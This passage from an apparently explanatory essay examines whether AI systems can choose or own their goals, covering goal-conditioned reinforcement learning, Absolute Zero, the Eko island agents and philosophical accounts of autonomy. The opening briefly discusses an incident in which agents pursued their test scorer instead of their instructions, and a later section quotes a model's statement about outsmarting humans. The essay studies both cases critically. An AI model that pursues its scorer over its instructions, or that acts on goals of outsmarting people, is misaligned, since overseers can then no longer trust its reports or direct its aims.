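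Experiments could help distinguish these readings. Researchers could credibly tell an agent that it had already passed. An agent whose only goal was to pass should then stop, while one with a wider interest in scorers or in the group might continue. Researchers could also give agents solvable tasks and see whether the agents still helped others when helping meant failing. To test whether an agent follows its instructions or its scorer, they could keep the instructions the same and change the agent's beliefs about the scorer, as Højmark and colleagues did.

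Other evidence would have to come from the training. If copies of the system saved before reinforcement learning behaved the same way under the same instructions, the test and the instructions would be a more likely cause than a goal learned from reward. METR's investigation of the incident did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it appeared suddenly, work that could take weeks or months.

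## Systems that choose or invent goals during learning

OpenAI did not intend its agents to take on new goals during the Hugging Face incident. Other researchers deliberately build systems that set goals for themselves, mainly so that the systems can keep learning when nobody has given them a task. These systems differ in how much they decide. In order of increasing freedom, a system might:

- find subgoals on the way to a goal that people gave it
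- choose among goals that people listed
- generate new goals within a space that people defined
- change the standard by which it chooses goals

In *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues similarly rank robots, from those that carry out an assigned task, to those that set their own subgoals, to those with the "meta-task" of learning as much as possible. They exclude setting final goals from the scale because they consider it a mark of human or full autonomy.

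### Subgoals for a given goal

A robot that has to fetch a parcel from the next room must first get through the doorway. If it gets a reward only for touching the parcel, it may wander for hours before it learns anything. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the problem between two policies. A high-level policy picks a subgoal, such as a position on the floor, and a low-level policy gets a reward for reaching it. The high-level policy gets a reward only when the robot touches the parcel, so it learns to pick positions that lead to it.

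*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) reviews several ways to find useful subgoals. McGovern and Barto (2001), for example, looked for situations that many successful attempts have in common. Successful routes to the parcel may cross the first room differently, but they all go through the doorway.

The robot decides how to reach the parcel but not whether to fetch it. In most such systems, people also define the space of possible subgoals, such as the positions on a floor plan.

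### Policies that take a goal as an input

A system with many goals needs a way to switch between them. An ordinary policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$, chooses an action $a$ based only on the situation $s$, while a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, also takes a description of a goal $g$ as input. Suppose a robot arm slides a puck across a table marked with 100 numbered squares. From the same starting position, the arm should push the puck left if the goal is square 12 and right if the goal is square 19.

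Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, consisting of a compact description and a function that scores progress towards it. For the puck, the description could be the coordinates of the target square, $z_g$, and the scoring function could be

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(\varphi(s), z_g) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\varphi(s)$ is the puck's position in situation $s$, $D$ is the distance between two positions, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, perhaps 2 centimetres.

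An engineer can train a single network to reach all the squares, instead of a separate policy for each, so that it can use what it learns about one square to reach others. Schaul and colleagues (2015) found that such networks also generalise well to new goals.

Having the goal as an input makes it easier to test what a system is aiming at. Researchers had to rebuild the CoinRun levels to find out whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall. Someone can test whether the puck robot is aiming at square 12 by changing the input to 19 and seeing whether it pushes the puck the other way.

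### Learning from missed targets

The robot starts by pushing at random. If the puck is equally likely to stop on any square, only one attempt in 100 earns a reward, so the robot learns very slowly. Hindsight relabelling addresses this by treating a failed attempt as a success at reaching the square where the puck stopped.

Suppose the robot aims for square 40 and the puck stops on square 62. The training program copies the record of the attempt, replaces 40 with 62 in the copy and recomputes the reward. The copy counts as a success, so the update makes those movements more likely the next time the goal is 62. Every attempt that leaves the puck on the table now provides one success, about a hundred times as many as before. Colas and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 1993 and 2017, and think it helps to explain the recent interest in goal-conditioned learning.

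Relabelling requires a scoring function that the program can apply to any goal, including goals the robot wasn't pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner receives rewards for what it did but has no access to the function that computed them.

A relabelled record is much like a supervised example, with the situation and goal as the input and the movement as the correct answer. But the movement came from the robot instead of a person, and it counts as correct because of where the puck stopped. Luck can therefore make a wrong movement count as correct. If somebody bumped the table and the puck slid onto square 62, relabelling would still record the push as the correct way to reach that square.

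### The autotelic loop

Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it is intrinsically motivated to generate and pursue its own goals. The general algorithm in their survey repeats these steps:

1. Observe the starting situation, such as the positions of the arm and the puck.
2. Sample a goal, using a rule (the goal sampler) that gives each possible goal a probability.
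3. Attempt the goal by following the goal-conditioned policy, and store what happens.
4. Take a batch of stored experience, relabel it in hindsight, and score it with the agent's own scoring function.
5. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on those scores.
6. Update the goal sampler. More advanced agents also update how they describe goals and how they score them.

The environment never provides a reward. The simplest autotelic agents choose only which goal to try next. Their engineers supply everything else, including the goal descriptions, the range of valid goals and the scoring function. For the puck robot, engineers would have fixed the 100 squares, the 2-centimetre tolerance and the rule for updating the sampler.

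Some agents choose from an even shorter list of goals. Colas and colleagues mention one system with a separate reward for reaching each kind of object, such as guitars and keys. Its goal input is one number for each kind of object, set to 1 for the current goal and 0 for the others.

By the definition in the first section, a robot whose sampler draws a square at random also sets its own goal, so the definition is easy to satisfy. Colas and colleagues point out that many systems whose goals come from outside would become autotelic if we counted the goal generator as part of the agent. Their example is Agent57, a game-playing program. Before each training episode, a separate mechanism picks how much weight the agent should give to the game's rewards and how much to a reward for exploring. Agent57's designers didn't describe this as choosing a goal, but if we treat the mechanism as part of the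 agent, Agent57 sets its own goals, even though its code is the same.

So the label depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the agent. It matters more whether the choice of goals responds to anything the agent has learned. A random draw doesn't, but a sampler updated in step 6 does, because it favours different goals as the agent's abilities change.

### Learning progress

People often explore or practise without expecting a reward from anyone. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, and researchers imitate it by giving an agent rewards computed from its own experience. Some of these rewards are for gaining knowledge, for example by reaching situations the agent failed to predict, and an agent can collect them without having a goal. Autotelic agents get rewards for competence, meaning success at goals they set themselves.

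An agent with limited time has to decide which goals to practise. One common answer is to choose those with the most learning progress, which is the change in the agent's success rate between an earlier period and a recent one. Suppose the puck robot has five possible goals:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Learning progress (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the puck to a nearby square | 95% | 95% | 0 |
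| Slide it to a distant square | 20% | 45% | 25 |
| Slide it through a solid wall | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Toss a coin and get heads | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Bounce the puck off the table's edge | 70% | 60% | 10 |

If the robot chooses goals in proportion to their learning progress, it will spend 25/35, or about 71%, of its attempts on the distant square and 29% on the bounce shot. The bounce shot gets a share because learning progress is measured by the size of the change in performance, whether it rose or fell, so the robot returns to skills it is losing. Akakzia and colleagues (2021) also multiplied learning progress by the failure rate, which would raise the distant square's share to about 77%.

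Difficulty alone can be a poor guide for choosing goals. Some systems favour goals of intermediate difficulty, on the theory that the agent has the most to learn from them. Such a system might keep trying to make a coin land heads forever, because a 50% success rate looks like a half-learned skill.

But measuring progress takes many attempts. With 20 coin tosses in each period, luck alone would change the success rate by about 13 percentage points on average, and the robot would mistake this for progress. With 2,000 tosses, the average would be about 1.3 points. The robot also has to try neglected goals occasionally, or it won't detect when one of them becomes learnable.

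The robot now uses its own history to choose which goals to practise. But it didn't choose learning progress as the criterion, and nothing in the loop would lead it to adopt a different one.

### Inventing goals

The puck robot can only choose a square, but some other agents learn what counts as a possible goal. One method trains a network to generate images like those the agent has seen. The agent then picks a generated image and tries to make the world look like it. Its goals therefore resemble things it has already seen, which Colas and colleagues say drastically limits its chances of discovering new behaviour.

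Language allows more invention because words can be recombined. IMAGINE, an agent described in a 2020 paper by Colas and others, makes up goals in words. If such an agent had learned what "push the red ball" and "lift the blue box" meant, it could set itself the goal "lift the red ball" without having seen it happen. According to the survey, inventing goals improved the agent's exploration and generalisation. IMAGINE learned to score its goals from descriptions of what it had done while exploring, so the vocabulary of those descriptions limited what it could invent.

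Other agents work out their own goals without descriptions from people. In DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", an agent practises a set of numbered skills whose content nobody has specified. A second network predicts which skill the agent is using from the agent's situation, and the agent gets a reward when the prediction is correct. If skill 3 always leads to the left corner of a room and skill 7 to the right corner, the network can easily distinguish them, so both earn high rewards. The designers rewarded the agent for making its skills distinguishable, without telling it to go to a corner.

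None of these methods lets the agent change the standard by which it chooses goals. The puck robot, for example, could not switch from choosing goals for learning progress to choosing them for symmetrical patterns. An engineer could write a program that replaces the standard from time to time, but the program would need a rule for when to replace it and with what, and that rule would be fixed. If the agent learned the rule instead, it would do so under some other objective.

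### A language model that writes its own exercises

Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming usually needs many problems that people have written or selected. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model both write and solve the problems.

Each task involves a short program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add 3, so that an input of 4 gives 11. The model can turn this into three types of task:

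- Given the program and the input, predict the output (deduction).
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it (abduction).
- Given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program (induction).

The same model acts as proposer and solver. In the first two types of task, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the correct output. In the third, the proposer takes an existing program and supplies new inputs and a description. The solver then attempts the task and gets a reward of 1 if the computer confirms its answer.

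The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate over several attempts, $\bar r$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at a task and succeeds twice, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. The reward is 0.125 for a task solved seven times and zero for a task that the solver always or never solves. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks, much as AlphaGo Zero faced better opponents in self-play.

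This reward favours the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues say that it favours tasks of moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for one solved half the time.

The reward also measures difficulty instead of learning progress, so it can have the same problem as the coin toss. If the solver could only guess whether the result of some huge calculation was odd or even, the proposer would earn about 0.5 for such tasks indefinitely, even though the solver never improved. Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, which excludes programs with random output but not calculations that are too hard for the solver.

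The researchers trained several models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 already specialised for programming. The only example they gave the models was a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, this version's average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests, although none of its practice tasks came from those tests. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

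The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The Qwen model was already pretrained and used what it had learned to write its first programs.

Learning which tasks to set made only a modest difference. With the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the overall average from 39.8 to 46.8. When the researchers trained only the solver and did not reward the proposer's choices, the average still reached 45.4. So 5.6 of the 7 points came from practising on tasks that the model wrote and the computer checked. Showing the proposer examples of its past tasks and asking for something different helped more than rewarding its choices. Without those examples, the average was 43.8. The researchers ran these comparisons on only one model because their resources were limited.

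People had fixed the three types of task, the checking program and both rewards. Within those limits, the model could write any program that didn't use certain risky software packages. Any proposal that wasn't a valid task of the required type got a penalty, so the model couldn't switch to practising something else, such as poetry.

In one case, a version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and say such systems still need human oversight. But one sentence is poor evidence that the system had this goal. The training didn't reward outsmarting anyone, and the researchers didn't report that the model acted on the statement.

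### Language-model agents without a task

Absolute Zero's tasks shape the model's parameters during training. Language-model agents can also set goals while in use, although Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) say in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* that current agents still depend on outside instructions. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool tried to give an agent more freedom and studied its behaviour qualitatively. According to *Is this machine playing?* by Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), the agent kept its memory in files and proposed its own tasks because a stage of its program prompted it to. The agent chose the content of each task, but Nachkov and colleagues had decided that it would set itself tasks.

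Cloos and colleagues removed that stage to see what an agent would do without it. They gave a coding assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 control of a body on a simulated island and called the agent Eko. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko received text descriptions of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. It had no task or score. The researchers ran 13 copies separately for 30 hours each. Every hour, they reset the island and cleared the current conversation but kept Eko's notes.

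The copies built towers, climbed, laid out patterns, threw cubes through the ring and tested how objects behaved. One spelled its name in cubes. Another drew a new figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, checking its notes to avoid repeating itself. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, which required building something to climb on.

One copy claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, then worked out that the cycles were too quick for the cube to have left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. In Colas and colleagues' terms, it changed the scoring function for its own goal, which the puck robot can't do.

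To test whether this activity had taught the agents anything, the researchers gave them four goals and compared them with 13 new copies that had no notes. The experienced copies put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire in an hour, while the new copies averaged 3.5. Eight of the 13 experienced copies built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new copies. The experienced copies were no better at building a single tall tower.

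The model's parameters never changed, so any learning had to be in the notes. One copy had learned that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from its notes, its average number of towers fell from six to two, while its scores on the other three tasks didn't change. The notes could also hurt performance. One copy recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a platform.

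### How far the agent's goals were its own idea

Cloos and colleagues say that they didn't prompt Eko to generate tasks, create things, experiment or play. But in the main runs they gave it a persona by stating in a file that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. This came close to telling it what to do, so they ran five more copies without the file and with a shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The persona was therefore probably not the main cause of Eko's behavior, although five runs could easily miss a moderate effect.

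An automatic message from an outside program may have mattered more, because it kept the agents active while letting them choose what to do. Eko often ended its turn as if it had finished, and the program then told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The researchers kept this message when they removed the persona. They had also found in earlier trials that agents became less active after a few hours unless their sessions were reset.

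The choice of model made a large difference. Five copies running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities, even with the same persona. The GPT-5.5 copies spent more time resting or editing their files.

Many of Eko's goals came from human culture. An agent that had never learned from people would be unlikely to invent basketball or build a heart as a memorial to a lost ring. Shanahan's account of role play fits this well, since a curious character alone on an island might do these things. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned new facts about an unfamiliar world and used them later. Six copies discovered that a cube goes much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the researchers didn't know their simulator allowed. This is good evidence that the agents learned something new,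 but weaker evidence about where their goals came from, since a person can copy the idea of basketball from others and still discover a new way to throw.

People specified much less for Eko than for the puck robot or Absolute Zero. They gave it no list of goals, scoring rule or measure of progress. But they provided the island and the prompts, and Anthropic's training had already shaped what the model was inclined to do.

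### Is a fixed drive enough?

All of these systems choose goals using something that people provided, such as a measure of learning progress, a reward for difficult tasks or a model trained on human text. A natural objection is that the systems therefore don't set their own goals in any interesting sense.

Animals, too, may have nothing more than fixed drives from which they develop goals. A toddler who spends the morning putting lids on pots got her curiosity from evolution, but she came up with the activity herself. If we say that she set her own goal, then a fixed drive doesn't by itself disqualify a machine from doing the same. Van Lier and colleagues make a related distinction between constraints that determine what a system does and constraints that determine only the form of its behaviour. For example, the rule "go to square 12" sets a robot's goal, whereas "practise whatever you are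 improving at" leaves the goal open.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) think that states such as curiosity, care for others and relaxation are more likely than prediction or control of the environment to drive human and animal play. This view supports the idea that play comes from inner drives, but also suggests one drive might not be enough.

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) compared artificial drives with the behaviour of real animals. They built simulated fruit flies that could choose among seven actions, such as walking forward, turning left and grooming. They trained the flies using only intrinsic rewards, 20 in all, including rewards for surprise, varied experience and distinguishable skills. They then compared each kind of simulated fly with recordings of nine real flies, which had walked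 on a ball in the dark while researchers measured their brain activity.

In the real flies, activity in one small region of the brain weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later. Several of the simulated flies developed internal activity that also predicted their turns. DIAYN, the method that rewards distinguishable skills, gave the best overall match to the real flies' behaviour and brain activity. Its different skills also reproduced much of the variation between individual flies in how strongly they favoured left or right turns.

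The results show that a single fixed drive can produce varied, spontaneous movement similar to an animal's. They are weaker evidence that flies have this drive, because a different drive could produce similar movement, and the researchers picked the best match out of 20. Turning left on a ball is also much simpler than choosing a goal such as learning to juggle.

The reply may be right about curiosity, but animals have several drives that can conflict. A hungry fly has to choose between looking for food and exploring, and a tired child between sleep and one more try with the lids. Each simulated fly had only one drive, so the experiment couldn't show how an animal settles such conflicts. An animal that always follows its strongest drive still chooses by a fixed rule, though a more complicated one than the puck robot's. People sometimes seem to do more than this, as when someone who loves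 gambling decides to give it up.

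## What would make a goal the system's own

A system can set a goal that still seems to belong to someone else. When the puck robot picks square 62 because it is improving at long shots, it sets that goal itself, but engineers decided that it should practise whatever it is improving at. Many people would say that it is carrying out the engineers' project. A toddler who spends the morning putting lids on pots isn't carrying out anyone else's project. Some people explain this difference by where the goal came from, and others by how the system now relates to it.

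### The argument from design

A sceptic about machines can argue in three steps:

1. A goal is a system's own only if it doesn't derive from someone else's purposes.
2. Every goal of an artefact derives from its design, its training or its instructions, and so from the purposes of the people who supplied them.
3. So no artefact has goals of its own.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa defends something close to the second step. Her example is a program that monitors people's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when the signs are ambiguous it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. The program picks its own response, but it leans towards overestimating because its designers wanted people to seek help. Popa thinks that any goals such a system set for itself would be sub-goals of the ones in its design.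 She says the same of artificial organisms that could reproduce, since their offspring would exist because scientists found breeding cheaper than building each generation from scratch.

Popa's main concern is that people answer for what these programs do. We can agree without accepting the argument's conclusion. A dog's owner has to answer for its bites, even though it was the dog that wanted to bite.

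In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because the systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That description fits a spam filter better than the CoinRun agent, which ran to a wall that nobody had rewarded it for reaching.

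The CoinRun agent also shows that "derives from" has two meanings. Its designers' purposes caused its goal, since the agent would never have run anywhere without their reward, but the goal doesn't serve those purposes. If deriving from a purpose means serving it, the second premise is false, because training can produce goals that serve nobody's purposes. If it only means being caused by the purpose, the second premise is plausible, but the first excludes too many goals. Suppose a couple send their daughter to violin lessons because they want a musician in the family, and she comes to love playing. Her love of playing is her own, even though their purpose caused it.

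### Evolution and upbringing

The main objection to the argument is that human goals come from outside too. Evolution gave us hunger and a liking for company, and many of our other goals come from parents, schools and advertisers. If a goal that comes from outside can't be a system's own, then people have no goals of their own either.

The sceptic can reply that evolution isn't an agent and has no purposes. That answers the hunger example but not the violin one. It also makes ownership depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose two women love farming equally, but one was conceived by accident and the other because her parents wanted help on the farm. It would be strange to conclude that only the first woman's love of farming is her own.

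Smith (2020), in *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, offers another argument that our goals are our own rather than evolution's. She is responding to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who saw no interesting distinction between biological purposes, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood, and the purposes people have in mind. Smith argues that an intention is purposeful in a proximate sense, while the brain mechanisms behind it are purposeful in an ultimate sense, and that the first doesn't reduce to the second. On this view, a dieter really is trying to eat less, whatever evolution shaped her appetite to do.

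The same distinction could apply to machines. If how a mechanism arose doesn't settle what a person is trying to do, then what engineers built a mechanism for may not settle what a machine is trying to do. But someone would first have to show that the machine has anything like an intention.

### Machine intentions

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that no machine could have a goal of its own. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) reconstructs her argument and replies to it. To frame the dispute, the paper distinguishes original agency, which people have, from derived agency. A machine with only derived agency extends its designer's agency, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

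According to Baker, an agent has to be able to form intentions. Forming an intention means thinking "I shall do this" and endorsing the thought, which takes a first-person perspective that no description of oneself can replace. Oedipus demands that someone find the killer of Laius without realising that he is the killer. He could collect any number of facts about the killer and still not think "that's me". Baker held that machines can only transform information by rules, and that no amount of information guarantees this last thought.

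Berkich thinks that her account of intention is too demanding even for people. A caveman who had to think "I shall climb this tree" before escaping from a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time he needed to get away. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account, in which someone acts intentionally when a favourable attitude towards an outcome, together with a belief about how to bring it about, causes the action in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes lucky accidents. Suppose a man who hopes to reach England boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario, and a hijacker diverts it to England. His wish and belief led him to board the plane, but he reached England by luck. Davidson's account doesn't mention the word "I", and Berkich argues that a machine could have the required belief about itself without being conscious of itself.

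He also thinks that Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car that follows the notches someone cut in a plastic disk. Real machines can sense their surroundings, learn by trial and error, evolve through mutation and selection, and write new programs, as if the car cut new notches while driving. Alan Turing had already asked how a machine's rules could change if they fully describe how it will react. He answered that learning changes only less fundamental rules, and compared this to the Constitution of the United States.

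These replies show that a programmer need not foresee a machine's behaviour or supply all its information, but they give less support for the claim that its ultimate goals can be its own. In Berkich's real example, the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity mapped the ground and chose their own routes, but mission control told them where to go. Even the imaginary car adjusts its notches by checking whether it is getting closer to a goal someone gave it.

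Baker herself later argued that objects made for a purpose don't have a lesser status than natural objects. She expected the line between the two to blur, and mentioned computer programs that mutate, reproduce and compete.

### Imposed purposes and unity of purpose

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) accepts that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But he argues that people currently impose those purposes from outside, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. He argues that this is true even of AI systems that pursue goals at odds with what people want.

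A goal that nobody wanted might still count as imposed if it is a by-product of one that somebody intended. The CoinRun agent runs to the wall only because running right used to lead to the coin, so the designers' purpose still explains why it runs. However, the violinist's love of playing might also be a by-product, if her parents only wanted to keep her busy on Saturdays. Shea's distinction therefore has to rest on something that organisms have and current AI systems lack.

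Shea works out that condition in an article in the journal *Mind & Language*. According to his summary, purposes arise in the natural world "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", in a way that is absent from current AI. He doesn't think this ties purposes to biology. He thinks AI systems could move towards having purposes of their own, and he already sees tiny hints of it. He would therefore accept that a machine had its own purposes if they arose in the way an organism's do. Disobeying its makers wouldn't be enough. Nor would becoming more capable, since he thinks developers could choose to build ever more powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purpose.

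In an earlier paper, *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea argues that to be an agent at all, a system needs fairly stable ways of balancing its goals. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' respect, and so doesn't gorge himself. If he put food first at one moment and respect first at the next, he would keep undermining his own efforts. Theories like Dennett's, which base goals on patterns of behaviour, already require this coherence, because we can't predict what someone will do from goals that keep cancelling each other out. Theories that base goals on what is inside the system have to add it as a requirement. Shea thinks more sophisticated systems need this coherence more, since having more ways of choosing actions gives them more ways of undermining themselves.

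Unity of purpose matters to ownership because a goal can belong to a system only if something in the system lasts long enough to own it. A language model that keeps changing character may not meet this condition. But unity doesn't by itself make a goal the system's own. A chess engine has unity of purpose because it has only one goal, and, as Shea points out, engineers can also supply unity through design or training.

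### Weak and strong autonomy

Engineers call the hospital robot autonomous because it plans how to reach a goal that people set. *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019) explains that philosophers usually mean something stronger. For Kant, autonomy meant giving oneself the law, or deciding what goal or principle to act on. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025) calls the engineers' kind weak autonomy and the philosophers' kind strong autonomy. An intelligent servant who wants only to carry out instructions has weak autonomy.

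Yamada says that a machine needs only basic functions such as perception and memory, plus a function that weighs the information and selects an action, to have weak autonomy. For strong autonomy, it also needs a function that can rebuild the others, including the standards by which it evaluates actions. Yamada says that standard reinforcement learning lacks this last function, because designers usually fix the reward and the learner can't revise it.

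*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) describes a common view that a rational machine would never use such a function to change its ultimate goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to collect stamps could rewrite itself to collect coins instead. It predicts that it will collect 1,000 stamps if it keeps its goal and 10 if it changes it. Because it can judge the change only by the number of stamps, it keeps its goal.

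Totschnig thinks this view makes questionable assumptions about goals. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world and of itself might change its final goal as that understanding developed. For example, suppose a company builds a machine to carry out its founder's wishes, and the machine discovers that the marketing department invented the founder. It can't keep its goal, because those wishes don't exist, so it has to work out what, if anything, to pursue instead. Totschnig claims only that full autonomy is possible in principle, not that anyone can build a fully autonomous machine today.

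The ability to revise its goals isn't enough to make them a system's own. A program that drew a new ultimate goal by lottery every morning would revise its goals constantly, but we would hardly call any of them its own. The ability isn't always necessary either. A father may be unable to stop wanting his daughter to live, and that goal is as much his own as any goal could be.

### Standards that come from staying alive

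Enactive accounts of the mind, which stress an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, explain where a system's own standards could come from. In the University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026), the researcher Egbert says that agency requires "being a system for which events and things matter". An organism keeps itself going, and this gives it a perspective from which some things are good and others harmful. A bacterium must take in food and repair its membrane to continue existing, so poison is bad for it whether or not anyone decides that it is.

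Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, ask two questions about AI systems: whether a system can assess its own behaviour, and whether the standards come from the system. Their answers are roughly these:

| Kind of system | Does it assess its own behaviour? | Where do its standards come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learner, including a language model | No | Human data and labels |
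| Control system that tracks a target | Yes, from moment to moment | A target that people set |
| Reinforcement learner | Yes, over whole sequences of actions | A reward that people define |
| Agent with intrinsic motivation or goal discovery | Yes | Partly its own experience, but not its own organisation |

The first row understates what current language-model agents do. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again is assessing its work, even if someone else wrote the tests. The last column is more striking because Sutton has long argued that reinforcement learners have goals and language models don't, yet both fall short of this stricter standard. Rafiee and Sutton say that no existing approach achieves full autonomy in the enactive sense.

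They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest it could involve maintaining its battery, hardware or learned skills. A robot vacuum already returns to its charger when its battery runs low. But its designers built it to do that because they wanted clean floors, and if the battery runs flat, the owner can recharge it and it will work as before, whereas a bacterium that stops maintaining itself dies.

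The enactivist account also explains goals that serve survival, such as drinking when thirsty, better than goals that threaten it. A prisoner on hunger strike for a political cause is pursuing her own goal while starving the body that, on this account, supplies her standards. An enactivist could reasonably reply that she is maintaining something else, such as her identity as a member of a movement. But this reply weakens the contrast with machines, since a chatbot might also maintain a consistent character.

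### Ownership by degrees

Some accounts replace the search for a single dividing line with a profile. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions of agency:

- Goal-directedness: how far the system seeks out certain states and keeps to them despite disturbances.
- Autonomy: how far it can start acting by itself and rely on what it has learned.
- Efficacy: how far it can affect the world without someone's help.
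- Planning: how far ahead it can make decisions that depend on one another.
- Intentionality: how far it can act for reasons, and reflect on them.

One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. So there may be no answer to whether AlphaGo or a cat is more of an agent. AlphaGo can plan a long way ahead in Go, but a cat acts in the physical world and does so without being prompted.

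Two of Dung's dimensions, autonomy and intentionality, help determine whether a goal is the system's own. A system is highly autonomous only if it can develop goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it, as a cat picks up new preferences during its life. Dung therefore counts an unintended learned goal as a step towards autonomy, whereas on Shea's view the system's purposes are still externally imposed. For intentionality, Dung suggests that a system makes its reasons its own if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them, but he leaves open whether there are other ways.

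None of the five dimensions depends on where a system came from. Dung leaves origins out because a definition that required evolution would rule out any machine as an agent in advance, even one that behaved and functioned exactly like a person. The sceptic could accept this about agency and still insist that origins matter for ownership, since an agent can work entirely for other people's goals, as the servant does. But the sceptic would then have to explain why origins matter for ownership and not for agency.

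In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe agency through seven capacities. An agent can represent its situation, pursue goals, estimate the value of its options, decide, plan, and learn when results differ from what it expected. The seventh capacity, autonomy, is doing these things more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a suitable piece of reef has these capacities at a low level, and so does a robot vacuum that learns the layout of a room.

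Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most AI systems' goals, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, while the systems form only sub-goals and plans. They don't think agency has to work this way, because animals and people also change their end goals. They explain that wired-in responses take little effort and work well in familiar conditions, but make an agent slow to adapt when conditions change. If they are right, developers who want flexible systems have a reason to let them adjust their end goals too, so people's current control over those goals may only reflect how systems are built today.

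### The regress of standards

We could go further and require a system to choose both its goals and the standards it uses to choose them. The puck robot chooses squares by learning progress. For that standard to be its own, the robot would have to have chosen it. But choosing between standards takes a further standard, which the robot would also have to have chosen, and so on. Since no robot has had time to make infinitely many choices, the chain must end with a standard that the system didn't choose.

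People don't choose every standard behind their goals either. A student chooses medicine because she wants to help the sick, and she wants to help them because she thinks suffering is bad. If we keep asking why, we reach something she never chose. So if owning a goal requires choosing every standard behind it, nobody owns any goals. A sceptic who thinks people do own some goals has to drop this requirement, and can't then use it against machines.

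One reply is that the chain can end with the student's concern about suffering. She didn't choose this concern, but she can reflect on it and approve of it, as Dung's intentionality requires. However, she must approve of it by some standard, so the regress could start again with that standard. It stops only if her standards can support one another without any of them being more basic than the others.

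Another reply is that people revise their standards gradually, from within. *Creating Complex Goals* describes an infant who wants both to explore and to stay close to a caregiver. The infant finds that a smile from across the room can replace being held, which lets the infant explore further. Catching the caregiver's eye then becomes a goal in its own right. The infant doesn't need a master standard to choose this goal, because it grows out of a conflict between two existing ones. Later conflicts lead to more abstract and longer-term goals.

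Adults can revise their principles in a similar way. A man brought up to value loyalty and honesty finds out that his brother is stealing from work, and decides that loyalty doesn't require him to lie about it. Years later, a friend's illness persuades him that honesty doesn't require him to say everything he thinks. He has used each principle to correct the other. If he rewrote a tenth of his standards every year, about 12% of the originals would be left after twenty years.

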